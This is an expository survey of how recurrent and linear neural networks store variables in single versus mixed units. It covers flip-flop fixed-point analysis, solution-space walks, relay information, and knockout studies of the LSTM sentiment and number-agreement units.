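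Another set of linear networks was trained to output position in a 3-by-3 room and displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. Position and reward stayed in separate units as the share of rooms with fixed reward places rose, and mixed only when every room had them, because even a small share of rooms with random rewards makes all the combinations of position and reward possible.

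A related simulation shows how units that each encode one variable can be mistaken for units that encode a mixture. The network tracked three objects, scattered at random 80% of the time and placed in a diagonal line otherwise. Each unit encoded the position of one object. When the researchers left the third object out of their analysis, its units appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two, because the objects' positions were correlated.

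### Why unit axes are special

Like tanh, ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Two units with inputs 1 and −1 have activities 1 and 0. If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls unit axes that are special in this way a privileged basis, but says that variables often don't line up with them.

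*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that after a random rotation of a trained layer's activities in image classifiers, retraining could not restore the network's accuracy. The error rose about as much as if the layers up to that point had never been trained. Networks trained from different starting weights did not develop matching units, so the importance of the axes within each network does not imply that every network has the same natural set of variables on them.

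Non-negative activation functions seem to align variables with units more than tanh does. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) scored how selectively knockouts could impair one of two tasks in recurrent networks. Knocking out groups of units scored 0.59 with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, but 0.00 with tanh. Removing rotated directions instead of units raised the tanh score to 0.37.

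### When variables outnumber units

The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues assumes more units than variables. If there are fewer units than variables, some units have to represent more than one variable. If each of d units can take 2^p distinguishable values, the whole hidden state can take 2^(dp) values. A network that has to distinguish M situations therefore needs 2^(dp) ≥ M, or d ≥ log₂(M)/p.

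In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to nested brackets, with k types of bracket and at most m open at once. After "( [ {", the network has to remember all three brackets in order, because they must close as "} ] )". There are k^m possible lists of m open brackets, so any network needs at least m log₂(k)/p units.

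They then compared constructions that reach this limit more or less closely. The last column uses 100,000 bracket types, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of three:

| Code | Units | k = 100,000, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per complete list | about k^(m+1) | 10²⁰ |
| One unit per type at each depth (LSTM) | mk | 300,000 |
| Shared binary code at each depth (LSTM) | 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m | 150 |
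| Lower bound, one bit per unit | m log₂ k | 50 |

A plain recurrent network needs twice as many units as the LSTM in the second and third rows because it holds two versions of the list, one for an opening bracket and one for a closing bracket. The input turns off the version that doesn't match. An LSTM needs only one version because it can use its gates to add or erase an item in place.

The shared code gives each bracket type a binary number. With four types, two units could hold 00, 01, 10 or 11. A readout for 01 that used only the second unit would respond just as strongly to 11, so Hewitt and colleagues appended the opposite of each bit. The pattern 01 becomes 0110, and 11 becomes 1100. A readout for 01 that adds the second and third units gets 2 for the correct type and at most 1 for any other, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

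No single unit in this code identifies a bracket, but each depth has its own units. The code is therefore distributed across bracket types and separate across positions in the list. Whittington and colleagues found that the energy argument instead favours separate units for each category, which would take 100,000 units per depth here.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units in the third row, from 6 for two bracket types and depth three to 100 for 128 types and depth five. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting the closing bracket was below 10⁻⁴, even on sequences longer than any in training. So the networks can learn the task with this much memory, but accuracy alone does not show that they learned the binary code.

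### Optimal codes and learned codes

The energy theorems need the assumption that activity is a linear function of the variables. Whittington and colleagues originally omitted it from a second theorem, about networks that receive only mixtures of the variables. They later corrected the theorem and published a counterexample to the original, with two independent variables distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Two units encode the positive and negative parts of the variables' sum, and two more do the same for their difference. Each unit is silent when its part is zero, so none needs a bias. This mixed code has an energy of 2/3, while the best linear code has 4/3.

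However, splitting the original variables into positive and negative parts also has a cost of 2/3, so in this example nonlinearity removes the advantage of separate units but doesn't make mixed units better. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to some nonlinear networks and uses it to explain why splitting a variable in two is optimal for the dense codes of the retina but not for sparse codes in the cortex.

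The prediction also depends on how energy is measured. If energy is the sum of the activities instead of the sum of their squares, a mixed code can use the same amount of energy as a separate one, even when the variables' extreme values occur in every combination.

Training may also stop short of the optimum or favour a different code before reaching it. According to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), ReLU networks can learn faster when units serve several purposes, which biases them towards mixed codes.

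Noise during training can have the opposite effect. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks without recurrence to sort 500-bit patterns into ten classes. They called a hidden unit local if its activity for one class never overlapped with its activity for the other nine. Usually no more than 10% of the units were local. Ordinary training produced 18 local units on average. Switching off a random 90% of the hidden units during training raised the average to 74, though switching off 20% made little difference. Gale and colleagues suggest that a distributed code is damaged whenever units drop out, while a local code is damaged only if its own unit does. With 74 local units for ten classes, many classes must have had several local units.

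## The internal states of networks trained to remember a few bits

A network trained on the three-bit flip-flop task usually has eight stable hidden states, one for each combination of bits, roughly at the corners of a cube. Researchers found these states by searching for fixed points. The task does not require this arrangement, because a series of small weight changes can remove all eight fixed points while the network still gives the right answers.

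### Finding fixed points by minimising speed

Running a network until its state settles finds attractors but misses saddles, because the state moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak searched instead for hidden states at which the network's speed is zero. Suppose the input is constant and F(h) is the state that follows h. The quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

This is half the sum of the squared changes in all the units' activities, so it is zero only at a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time and used the rate of change instead of F(h) − h. The discrete version appears in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026).

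An optimiser adjusts the entries of a hidden state to lower q, which is different from letting the network run. For the one-unit memory with a self-connection of 2, q(h) = ½(tanh(2h) − h)². Starting from 0.01, the network moves up to 0.96, but the optimiser moves down to the unstable fixed point at 0.

The next step is to linearise, which means replacing the network near a fixed point with a simpler linear one. A small departure δ from the fixed point becomes Jδ one step later. J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each unit's next activity depends on each unit's present activity. For tanh units at a fixed point h,

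J_ij = (1 − h_i²) W_ij

In the one-unit memory, J is 2 at zero and about one-sixth at ±0.96. With many units, J has eigenvectors, which are directions along which it multiplies a departure by a number, the eigenvalue. A direction is stable if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. An attractor has no unstable directions, while a saddle has at least one stable and one unstable direction.

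Sometimes the optimiser stops where q is small but not zero. If the one-unit memory receives a constant input of 0.55, its negative fixed point no longer exists, but a unit that starts at −0.96 still takes about 25 steps to cross zero, and near −0.72 it moves by less than 0.01 per step. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost of a fixed point. They also linearised around ghosts and other slow points, because a memory that only has to last a short time still works if the state drifts slightly. In a 100-unit network that output the average of the last two pulses, they found only two true fixed points but a sheet of slow points, which held both values.

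### Eight memories and the points between them

Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network had 1,000 units. They drove it through every possible switch between memories, randomly picked 600 of the hidden states it passed through, and minimised q starting from each one, with the input set to zero. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and they formed a cube when plotted along the three directions in which the network's activity varied most.

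For comparison, three one-unit memories side by side would have 27 fixed points, because each unit can rest at −0.96, 0 or 0.96. A fixed point has one unstable direction for each unit at zero.

| Unstable directions | Three one-unit memories | Sussillo and Barak's network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

The three one-unit memories have exactly one saddle on each of the cube's 12 edges. The trained network had more than one saddle between some pairs of memory states. It also had two fixed points with four unstable directions each, which had no obvious use.

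The saddles with one unstable direction mark the threshold for switching between memories, much as zero does in the one-unit memory. Sussillo and Barak studied the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the input pulse in small steps from zero to full size. As the pulse grew, the hidden state came closer to a saddle, and then crossed to the other memory.

The number of saddles depends on the network's design as well as the task. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes a hand-built model that uses two dimensions for each bit instead of one. For two bits, the model switches among four stable points through eight saddles, each with one unstable direction. A pair of one-unit memories has only four such saddles.

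The readout partly explains the cube. Each output is a weighted sum of activities, and the correct outputs for the eight memories are (±1, ±1, ±1). Any network that solves the task must therefore have hidden states that form a cube, perhaps a skewed one, in the three dimensions that the readout uses. The other 997 dimensions of a 1,000-unit network are readout-null, so the eight states can differ there in any way, or even keep moving, without changing the outputs. Sussillo and Barak's analysis was needed to show that their network settled at eight points and that the cube accounted for much of the variation in its activity.

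Their training method may have encouraged this. It adjusted only the readout weights, so training could change the recurrent connections only through the three outputs that fed back into the network. But *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) reports the same cube in networks trained by gradient descent.

### From a bit to a direction

If the eight states form a cube or a skewed cube, a simple formula describes them:

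h = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + a₃e₃

Here c is the centre, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three bits, each +1 or −1, and each e is a list with one entry per unit. Flipping the first bit from −1 to +1 moves the state by 2e₁, whatever the other two bits are, so the first bit corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states.

A unit's activity depends on its entries in all three lists. If those entries are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and its entry in c is zero, its activity is 0.1 both when the bits are (+1, −1, +1) and when they are (−1, +1, +1), so the unit has a mixed code. It would have a single-unit code for the first bit only if its entry in e₁ were the only nonzero one of the three and no other unit were needed to read the bit.

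The direction in which a bit is stored can also differ from the direction used to read it. Suppose a network with two units stores the first bit along e₁ = (1, 0) and the second along e₂ = (1, 1). Reading only the first unit would give the sum of the two bits. Readout weights of (1, −1) recover the first bit, because they give 1 for e₁ and 0 for e₂.

One reason not to expect these directions to match the units' axes is that training starts from random weights, which give no unit a special connection to any bit. In a random direction through a 64-dimensional space, each unit accounts on average for 1/64 of the squared length, and the chance that any unit accounts for more than half is below one in a hundred million. But the few one-bit units in Dinc and colleagues' rank-2 network suggest that training does not leave the directions random, so researchers need to measure how closely bits line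 up with units in each network.

*Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* shows four networks trained on the same task, each with its cube at a different orientation. These differences in orientation are weak evidence about the units. Plots like these use the directions of greatest variation as axes, but if the bits are independent and the cube's edges are equal and perpendicular, the activity varies equally in every direction through the cube, so its orientation in the plot depends on small accidents of sampling. A stronger reason not to compare unit 17 in one network with unit 17 in another is that units are numbered arbitrarily.

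### What separately trained networks share

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared 2,880 flip-flop networks. They varied the architecture (plain, LSTM, GRU or a simpler gated design), the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the network size (three values) and the strength of the weight penalty (four values), and trained each combination from 30 random starts. In every design, the network's states formed a rough cube. But when the researchers used the best linear transformation to match one network's activity to another's, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function, so the detailed shape of the cube depended on both.

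The connections between fixed points varied much less. For each network, the researchers drew a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network near each point 100 times and recorded where it went, which gave the probability of moving from that point to any other. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The comparison left out the fewer than 10% of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number.

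In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked what makes trained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including the flip-flop. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next step, then measured the distance between two networks' rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They compared weights after reordering the units to get the closest match. To compare behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those in training.

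| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training reshapes internal activity more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of size while holding constant how strongly training reshapes the network's activity. In ordinary training, larger networks often rely more on their random initial weights, which can make their dynamics less alike.

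Two of the measures are hard to interpret for the flip-flop. The comparison of weights allows for reordering units but not for flipping their signs, so it can count equivalent tanh networks as different. The behavioural test doubled the length of each trial, but if pulses arrive at the same rate, the networks typically don't have to hold a bit any longer. A third measure, the comparison of dynamics, ignores rotations, so two networks can count as alike even if one keeps a bit mostly in one unit and the other spreads it over many.

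### How often training misses the simplest solution

Trained networks often have more structure than the task needs. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, measured how often this happens in networks where only a few units apply ReLU and the rest are linear. Each on-off combination of the ReLU units defines a region of the hidden-state space. Inside a region the network is exactly linear apart from a constant, so its fixed point can be found with algebra instead of a search.

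Except in special cases, a region contains at most one fixed point, so a network with Q fixed points needs at least Q regions. P ReLU units define at most 2^P regions, so P must be at least log₂ Q. A network with all 27 fixed points of the three one-unit memories would need at least five ReLU units, because four define at most 16 regions.

Training often failed to find a minimal solution even when the network had enough units for one. From 30 random starts, direct training reached one in about 48% of runs for two bits with four ReLU units, and about 29% for three bits with six. Tamura and Tanaka then trained larger networks with ten ReLU units and looked for units that they could make linear without merging two regions that had separate fixed points. They made those units linear gradually, over 200 training steps, while the smaller network learned to imitate the larger one. The success rates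 rose to about 92% for two bits and 78% for three.

All the minimal networks had the memory states in the right places, but their saddles were less regular. Tamura and Tanaka compared the saddles' positions with an ideal grid, in which every bit is at −1, 0 or +1. For three bits, directly trained networks had only 24% of the saddles in the expected places, and the reduced networks had 41%. The task fixes the outputs at the memory states, but a saddle can function in many positions. "Minimal" here refers to the number of linear regions a network visits. The number of units stayed the same, so a minimal solution need not give each bit its own unit.

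### Changing the weights while keeping the outputs

Comparing separately trained networks shows only the solutions that training tends to find. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Ann Huang and colleagues looked beyond these by starting from a trained network and changing its weights step by step while holding its outputs nearly fixed.

Their method first measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting network:

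L(θ) = ½ × average of |f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)|²

Here θ is the list of all the weights, θ₀ is its starting value, f gives the outputs and x ranges over sample inputs. At θ₀, L and its slope in every direction are zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises L by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H (the Hessian) is the table of second derivatives. The outputs change quickly in directions where the curvature given by H is large, and hardly change where it is close to zero. The 64-unit flip-flop networks had 4,611 adjustable parameters, and in about 96% of directions the curvature was less than a thousandth of its largest value.

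The researchers moved the weights a step in a flat direction, then made twelve small corrections to bring the outputs back. If the task error was still above 0.01, they undid the step and tried a shorter one. They recalculated the flat directions regularly, because a direction that is flat at one set of weights may be steep at the next. Some walks followed a random flat direction. In others, the researchers tried to make the network as different as possible from its starting point, either in how its hidden states were arranged or in how they moved from step to step. They ran three walks of each type from each of five trained networks.

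All five began with eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. On the undirected walks, one continuous surface with eight separate regions, one per memory, replaced the fixed points. The hidden states still formed eight tight clusters in the three dimensions that the readout uses, but in the other 61 they kept moving within their regions even without input. A unit's axis usually lies partly in both sets of dimensions, so in such a network a unit's activity can keep changing while the stored bits stay the same.

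The researchers then compared 131 networks, all with an accuracy above 0.999. These included the starting network, ten networks trained separately, and many from the nine walks that began at the starting network. The hidden states of the separately trained networks were arranged similarly to those of the starting network, and so were those of networks from the undirected walks. Comparing arrangements could therefore easily fail to reveal the loss of all eight fixed points. Networks from the steered walks differed much more from the starting network in the arrangement of their hidden states, although their weights had changed less than those of networks from the undirected walks.

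In a larger comparison, ten starting networks and forty more trained separately had almost the same arrangement of hidden states, but walks from every starting point led far from it. The separately trained networks alone would have made the cube look like a requirement of the task. On other tasks, solutions can vary more even without such walks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings developed qualitatively different solutions.

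Solutions can also differ in how many units they need. When the researchers steered a walk towards shrinking all of a unit's outgoing weights together, they could delete 53 of the 64 units and keep perfect accuracy on the task. The starting network made errors after even the first deletions they tried. When they resumed ordinary training for 8,000 steps from the ends of steered walks, the networks did not return to the usual solution, so the task itself does not push them back to it.

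### Where the matched networks differ

The networks behaved alike only on inputs like those in training. One type of steered walk, which changed how the hidden states were arranged, produced a network that recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its hidden state. The other type, which changed how the states moved, produced a network whose outputs drifted when it had to remember for a long time. As input pulses got weaker, this network and the one from the undirected walk made errors before the starting network did. Strong pulses caused problems only for the network from the undirected walk.

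These failures matter because the training task required little memory. With pulses on 30% of steps, a channel had less than a one in a thousand chance of going 20 steps without one, compared with about 36% at Maheswaranathan and colleagues' 5% rate. A slow drift that ruins a memory after 50 steps would hardly affect the score at the 30% rate. Training with longer gaps between pulses might rule out some of the alternatives, although the network that drifted within eight regions shows that the hidden state can move without damaging the outputs.

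The limit on error was also fairly loose. The original training stopped at a mean squared error of 0.00005, or a typical output error of about 0.007. The walks allowed a mean squared error of up to 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. Networks within that limit still get the sign of every bit right, but they do not compute exactly the same function as the original, so these results do not conflict with Albertini and Sontag's uniqueness theorem.

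### Why training usually produces fixed points

If other solutions exist, something in ordinary training must favour fixed points. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simple case in which a linear network receives one number and has to output it after a fixed delay. If large weights are penalised, the best network keeps the number in a single direction shared by the input, the recurrent weights and the readout. The value then barely changes during a long delay, much as it would at a fixed point. Gradient descent from small initial weights reaches nearly the same solution without an explicit penalty.

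If activity is penalized instead, the best networks start with a very small signal and pass it through a chain of directions, amplifying it at each stage, so that it reaches the readout only when it is due. For a delay τ and N units, the total squared activity is at least τ/N, and a chain can achieve about πτ/N. Such a network needs larger weights, and it amplifies noise along with the signal.

Such a chain would not solve the flip-flop task by itself, because the outputs have to be correct at every step and the timing of the next pulse is unpredictable. But networks can hold information in changing activity in other ways. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes flip-flop networks in which the state for a low output could be either a fixed point or a steady oscillation. In *Dynamical Phases of Short-Term Memory Mechanisms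 in RNNs*, Kurtkaya et al. (2025) trained about 80,000 networks on tasks where the response comes after a delay. Some networks used a set of slow points, and others used a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that the network repeats. The learning rate and small changes to the task, such as adding a period after the response, helped determine which one a network learned.

Memories held in changing activity are not always more fragile than those held at fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that were penalised during training if a linear formula could predict their activity from that of earlier networks. On every task studied, these networks held information in directions that changed over time instead of using fixed points and slow points. Some of them performed better than the standard solutions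 under difficult conditions not included in training.

An observer who looks only at the largest patterns of activity could misread such a network. In the low-activity networks that Qian and Pehlevan studied, the directions in which activity varied most differed from those in which a small disturbance during the delay most affected the output.

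## Measuring and removing single units

The eight corners of a flip-flop cube are positions of the whole hidden state, so they don't show what each unit contributes. Researchers study single units mainly by measuring how much information a unit holds about a remembered fact, or by removing the unit. The two methods often give different answers, mostly because networks hold the same information in several places.

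### Relay information

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, used both methods on very small networks. They trained plain tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 recurrent units, to hold three binary facts and report them after a delay. In the memory task, each fact is whether a sensor's reading was above or below the average. In the block task, a block moves in front of a simple camera, and the network reports its direction, size and brightness. The delay was either fixed at 1 to 5 steps or random within that range. They trained 20 networks of each design for every task and delay, 720 in all, and replaced any that did not reach 98% accuracy.

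They then measured relay information, which Hintze and Adami had defined for networks without recurrence in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Split the units into a group with activities Y_R and the rest, with activities Y_0. The group's relay information is

I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

where X_in is the fact that the network received and X_out is its answer. I_R is the number of bits that the fact, the answer and the group share and that the other units lack. If the network always answers correctly, I_R is how much the group reveals about the fact to someone who already knows the activity of every other unit.

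Two units and a fair bit b show how the measure works. In the last row, a is a second, independent fair bit.

| Code | Relay information of unit 1 | Of unit 2 | Of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 holds b, unit 2 is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units hold b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 holds a, unit 2 holds ab | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary mutual information reverses the single-unit values in the last two rows. Each copy of b carries one bit about b, while a and ab separately carry none. Relay information is closer to what a knockout measures. It is zero for a unit that the others can replace and positive for one they cannot, even if b can't be read from that unit alone.

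Twelve units can form 4,096 groups. To avoid testing them all, Hintze and colleagues started with every unit in the group and repeatedly moved out the unit whose removal left the most relay information, until one unit remained. This takes 77 calculations. Each unit's score is the relay information lost when it leaves the group. These scores can be misleading when a code is redundant. If three units hold exact copies of b, the group loses the whole bit of relay information when the first copy leaves, because the remaining copies add nothing to what is already outside the group. The first copy gets the full score and the other two get zero, although all three are identical.

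To check the rankings, the researchers set groups of units to zero just after the last fact arrived. They began with all 12 units, then used smaller groups of the units that ranked highest for one fact. In all three designs and both tasks, zeroing the units for a fact reduced accuracy on that fact more than on the other two, although zeroing large groups reduced accuracy on all three.

In every design, each fact was spread over several units, and some units carried more than one fact. Gates let a single unit keep a value by itself, but the GRUs and LSTMs did not learn to store each fact that way, even though their 12 units were more than enough for three bits.

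### Two facts in one unit

Hintze and colleagues give an example of how one unit can carry both the brightness and the size of a block:

| Block | Activity |
|---|---|
| Dark, large | −1.0 |
| Dark, small | −0.2 |
| Bright, small | 0.2 |
| Bright, large | 1.0 |

The sign gives the brightness and the distance from zero gives the size. Let b be +1 for bright and −1 for dark, and let s be +1 for large and −1 for small. The activity is then

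h = 0.6b + 0.4bs

The unit encodes both bits, but an experimenter could easily miss the one for size. The unit's average activity is zero for both large and small blocks, so comparing averages would suggest that it does not encode size. A single threshold on the activity cannot separate large from small either, because large blocks produce both the highest and the lowest values. The networks in this study computed their answers from weighted sums of unit activities, so they could not report size from a code like this without other units.

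Noise affects size and brightness differently. A disturbance of −0.3 makes the unit represent a small bright block as small and dark, but a large bright block is still represented as large and bright. Knocking the unit out by setting it to zero also affects the representation of size. Zero is closer to ±0.2 than to ±1, so any later stage that judged size by distance from zero would treat every block as small, which would be wrong only for the large ones. An experimenter who tested only small blocks would conclude that the unit has nothing to do with size.

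### Information that moves

A ranking of units at one time step may not hold at the next. In one set of tests, the networks received the three facts at steps 4, 7 and 10, and Hintze and colleagues calculated relay information separately at each step. In the GRUs and LSTMs, a fact settled in particular units within about three steps and stayed there. In the plain networks, it kept moving from unit to unit.

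The movement depended on training as well as design. Plain networks trained with one fixed delay showed it clearly, while those trained with random delays kept each fact in place, much as the gated networks did. This is probably because the readout weights are the same at every step. With a fixed delay, the hidden state has to suit those weights at only one step and can change freely before then. With random delays, it has to suit them at five different steps, which is simplest if it stays still.

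Hintze and colleagues describe the movement as random diffusion and suggest that it helps explain why plain networks do worse over long delays. But the plain networks answered with at least 98% accuracy at the delays they had trained on, so the moving information was not lost, though it had to reach a predictable place by the time of the answer. The effect of a knockout therefore depends on its timing, because a unit that is essential at step 11 may be idle at step 12.

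Some units are needed to change a memory rather than to hold it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that learned to imitate a system that jumps at random between a few states. In one network with two clusters of hidden states, small groups of "kick-neurons" pushed the activity from one cluster to the other. Silencing them trapped the network in whichever cluster it was in, and doubling their activity made the network's activity overshoot. A test that only measured whether the network could hold its current state would have missed their role.

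### Cells that follow quotations and lines

Language models predict the next character or word of a text, and recurrent networks were the standard kind before transformers replaced them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. When they coloured the text by the value of a single memory cell, some cells showed obvious patterns. One was on inside quotation marks. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character. Others responded to comments in the code or increased with the depth of indentation.

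The quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. They observed these cells but did not remove them, so the networks may also have tracked quotations elsewhere in less obvious ways.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted simple classifiers to the network's final cell values to judge whether other texts were positive or negative. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on one unit was 92.30% accurate, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units was 92.88% accurate. The researchers concluded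 that this one unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

The unit also affected the text the model generated. Reviews were favourable when Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 and unfavourable when they held it at −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews still included a positive sentence.

The two accuracies do not show that the other units know little about sentiment, because a second copy of the same judgement would not raise the score. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers without the sentiment unit. Their four datasets were the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), two sets of short film and product reviews (MR and CR), and IMDB:

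| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On IMDB, adding the other 4,095 units to the sentiment unit raises accuracy by 0.82 points, while adding the sentiment unit to the other 4,095 raises it by 0.51. Judged by these gains, both the sentiment unit and the rest of the network look almost irrelevant. On SST, Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone.

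The experiment removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's input but left it in place in the LSTM. The unit feeds into the other units at every step, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from it. The experiment therefore shows that this information is available elsewhere in the intact network, but not how the network would generate text without the unit.

The final cell values also depend heavily on the last few words, and seem to track the tone of the latest text more than the sentiment of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that averaged the cell values over the whole sentence did not have this problem. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in later language models, a single direction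 in activation space captures most of sentiment.

### Two units for singular and plural

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although the plural "cars" is closer. A language model therefore has to retain the subject's number past the second noun. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia does this. They set each of the network's 1,300 units (two layers of 650) to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

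Two units stood out, numbers 776 and 988. They were the only ones whose loss consistently brought accuracy close to chance (50%) on the difficult sentences. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than ten points:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
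| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. Whether a unit looked necessary depended heavily on the test sentences. On a mixed collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

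These units use their gates to keep the subject's grammatical number. When a singular subject arrives, the input gate of unit 988 opens and its cell stores a negative value. The forget gate then stays near 1, which preserves the value, and the input gate stays mostly closed, which keeps out the plural number of "cars". Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

A third unit, 1150, helps control these gates. Its cell activity rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after the verb, even if another verb comes in between. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units are strongly positive (8 and 11 standard deviations above the average connection), and those to their input gates are strongly negative (16 and 7 below). So while unit 1150 is active, the number units keep their stored values, and new nouns don't change them.

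Long-distance agreement in this network comes close to a single-unit code, but short-distance agreement does not. Knocking out any one unit did little damage to accuracy on easy sentences such as "the boy greets". Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder on all units except the two long-range ones at the moment the subject appeared. The decoder's output matched the subject's number for the next few words but began to reverse around the later noun "cars", because these units encode the number of the most recent noun. The researchers selected ten of these units by their output weights, and knocking them out reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than knocking out ten random units typically did. Knocking out these ten and the two long-range units also did more damage than knocking out random sets of 12.

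When the network chose the wrong verb form, the long-range units almost always still held the correct number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may have interfered. In such cases, an observer who read only units 776 and 988 would know the subject's number but wrongly expect the network to choose the right form.

### Knocking out pairs and sets

Sentiment is easy to read from the sentiment unit, but a classifier can do without that unit. Conversely, in the code that stores a in one unit and ab in another, removing the second unit makes b unrecoverable, even though that unit alone carries no information about b.

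Lakretz and colleagues used the activity of all the units in a trained network to predict how deeply each word sits in its sentence's grammatical structure. They picked out the units that contributed most to the prediction, the "syntax units". Only one of these, unit 1150, had an activity pattern they could easily interpret. Removing the whole group reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, but because the group included unit 1150, this does not show that the other units were necessary.

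Redundancy makes both kinds of unit harder to find. If another unit can take over, removing a readable unit does no harm, and removing an unreadable one doesn't either. Testing pairs can reveal this. Let D(i) be the damage from knocking out unit i, and D(i, j) the damage from knocking out both i and j. The interaction between them is

γ(i, j) = D(i, j) − D(i) − D(j)

Suppose losing a bit counts as damage of 1. If two units hold copies of the bit and either is enough, removing one does no damage and removing both does 1, so γ is +1. If the network needs both units, as with a and ab, removing either one does all the damage, so γ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the units do separate jobs, the damage from removing both is the sum of the damage from removing each, so γ is 0.

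*ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a clearly negative γ in a network wired from a map of a real nervous system. The task depended on three neurons in a walking circuit. For one pair of these neurons, γ was −0.89, because removing either one alone was enough to destroy performance on the task. For 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, γ was exactly zero.

Testing pairs may not be enough, however. The hundred-unit memory from earlier still holds its bit after losing 49 units, so removing any pair appears harmless if damage means losing the bit. The damage from removing a set equals the damage from removing each unit alone, plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) prove a version of this for experiments that replace activities with their values on another input. Twelve units have 4,083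 such interactions. The 1,300 units in the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues form about 840,000 pairs and more than 10²⁴ sets of ten, so researchers need some idea of which sets to try. Lakretz and colleagues chose theirs using the output weights.

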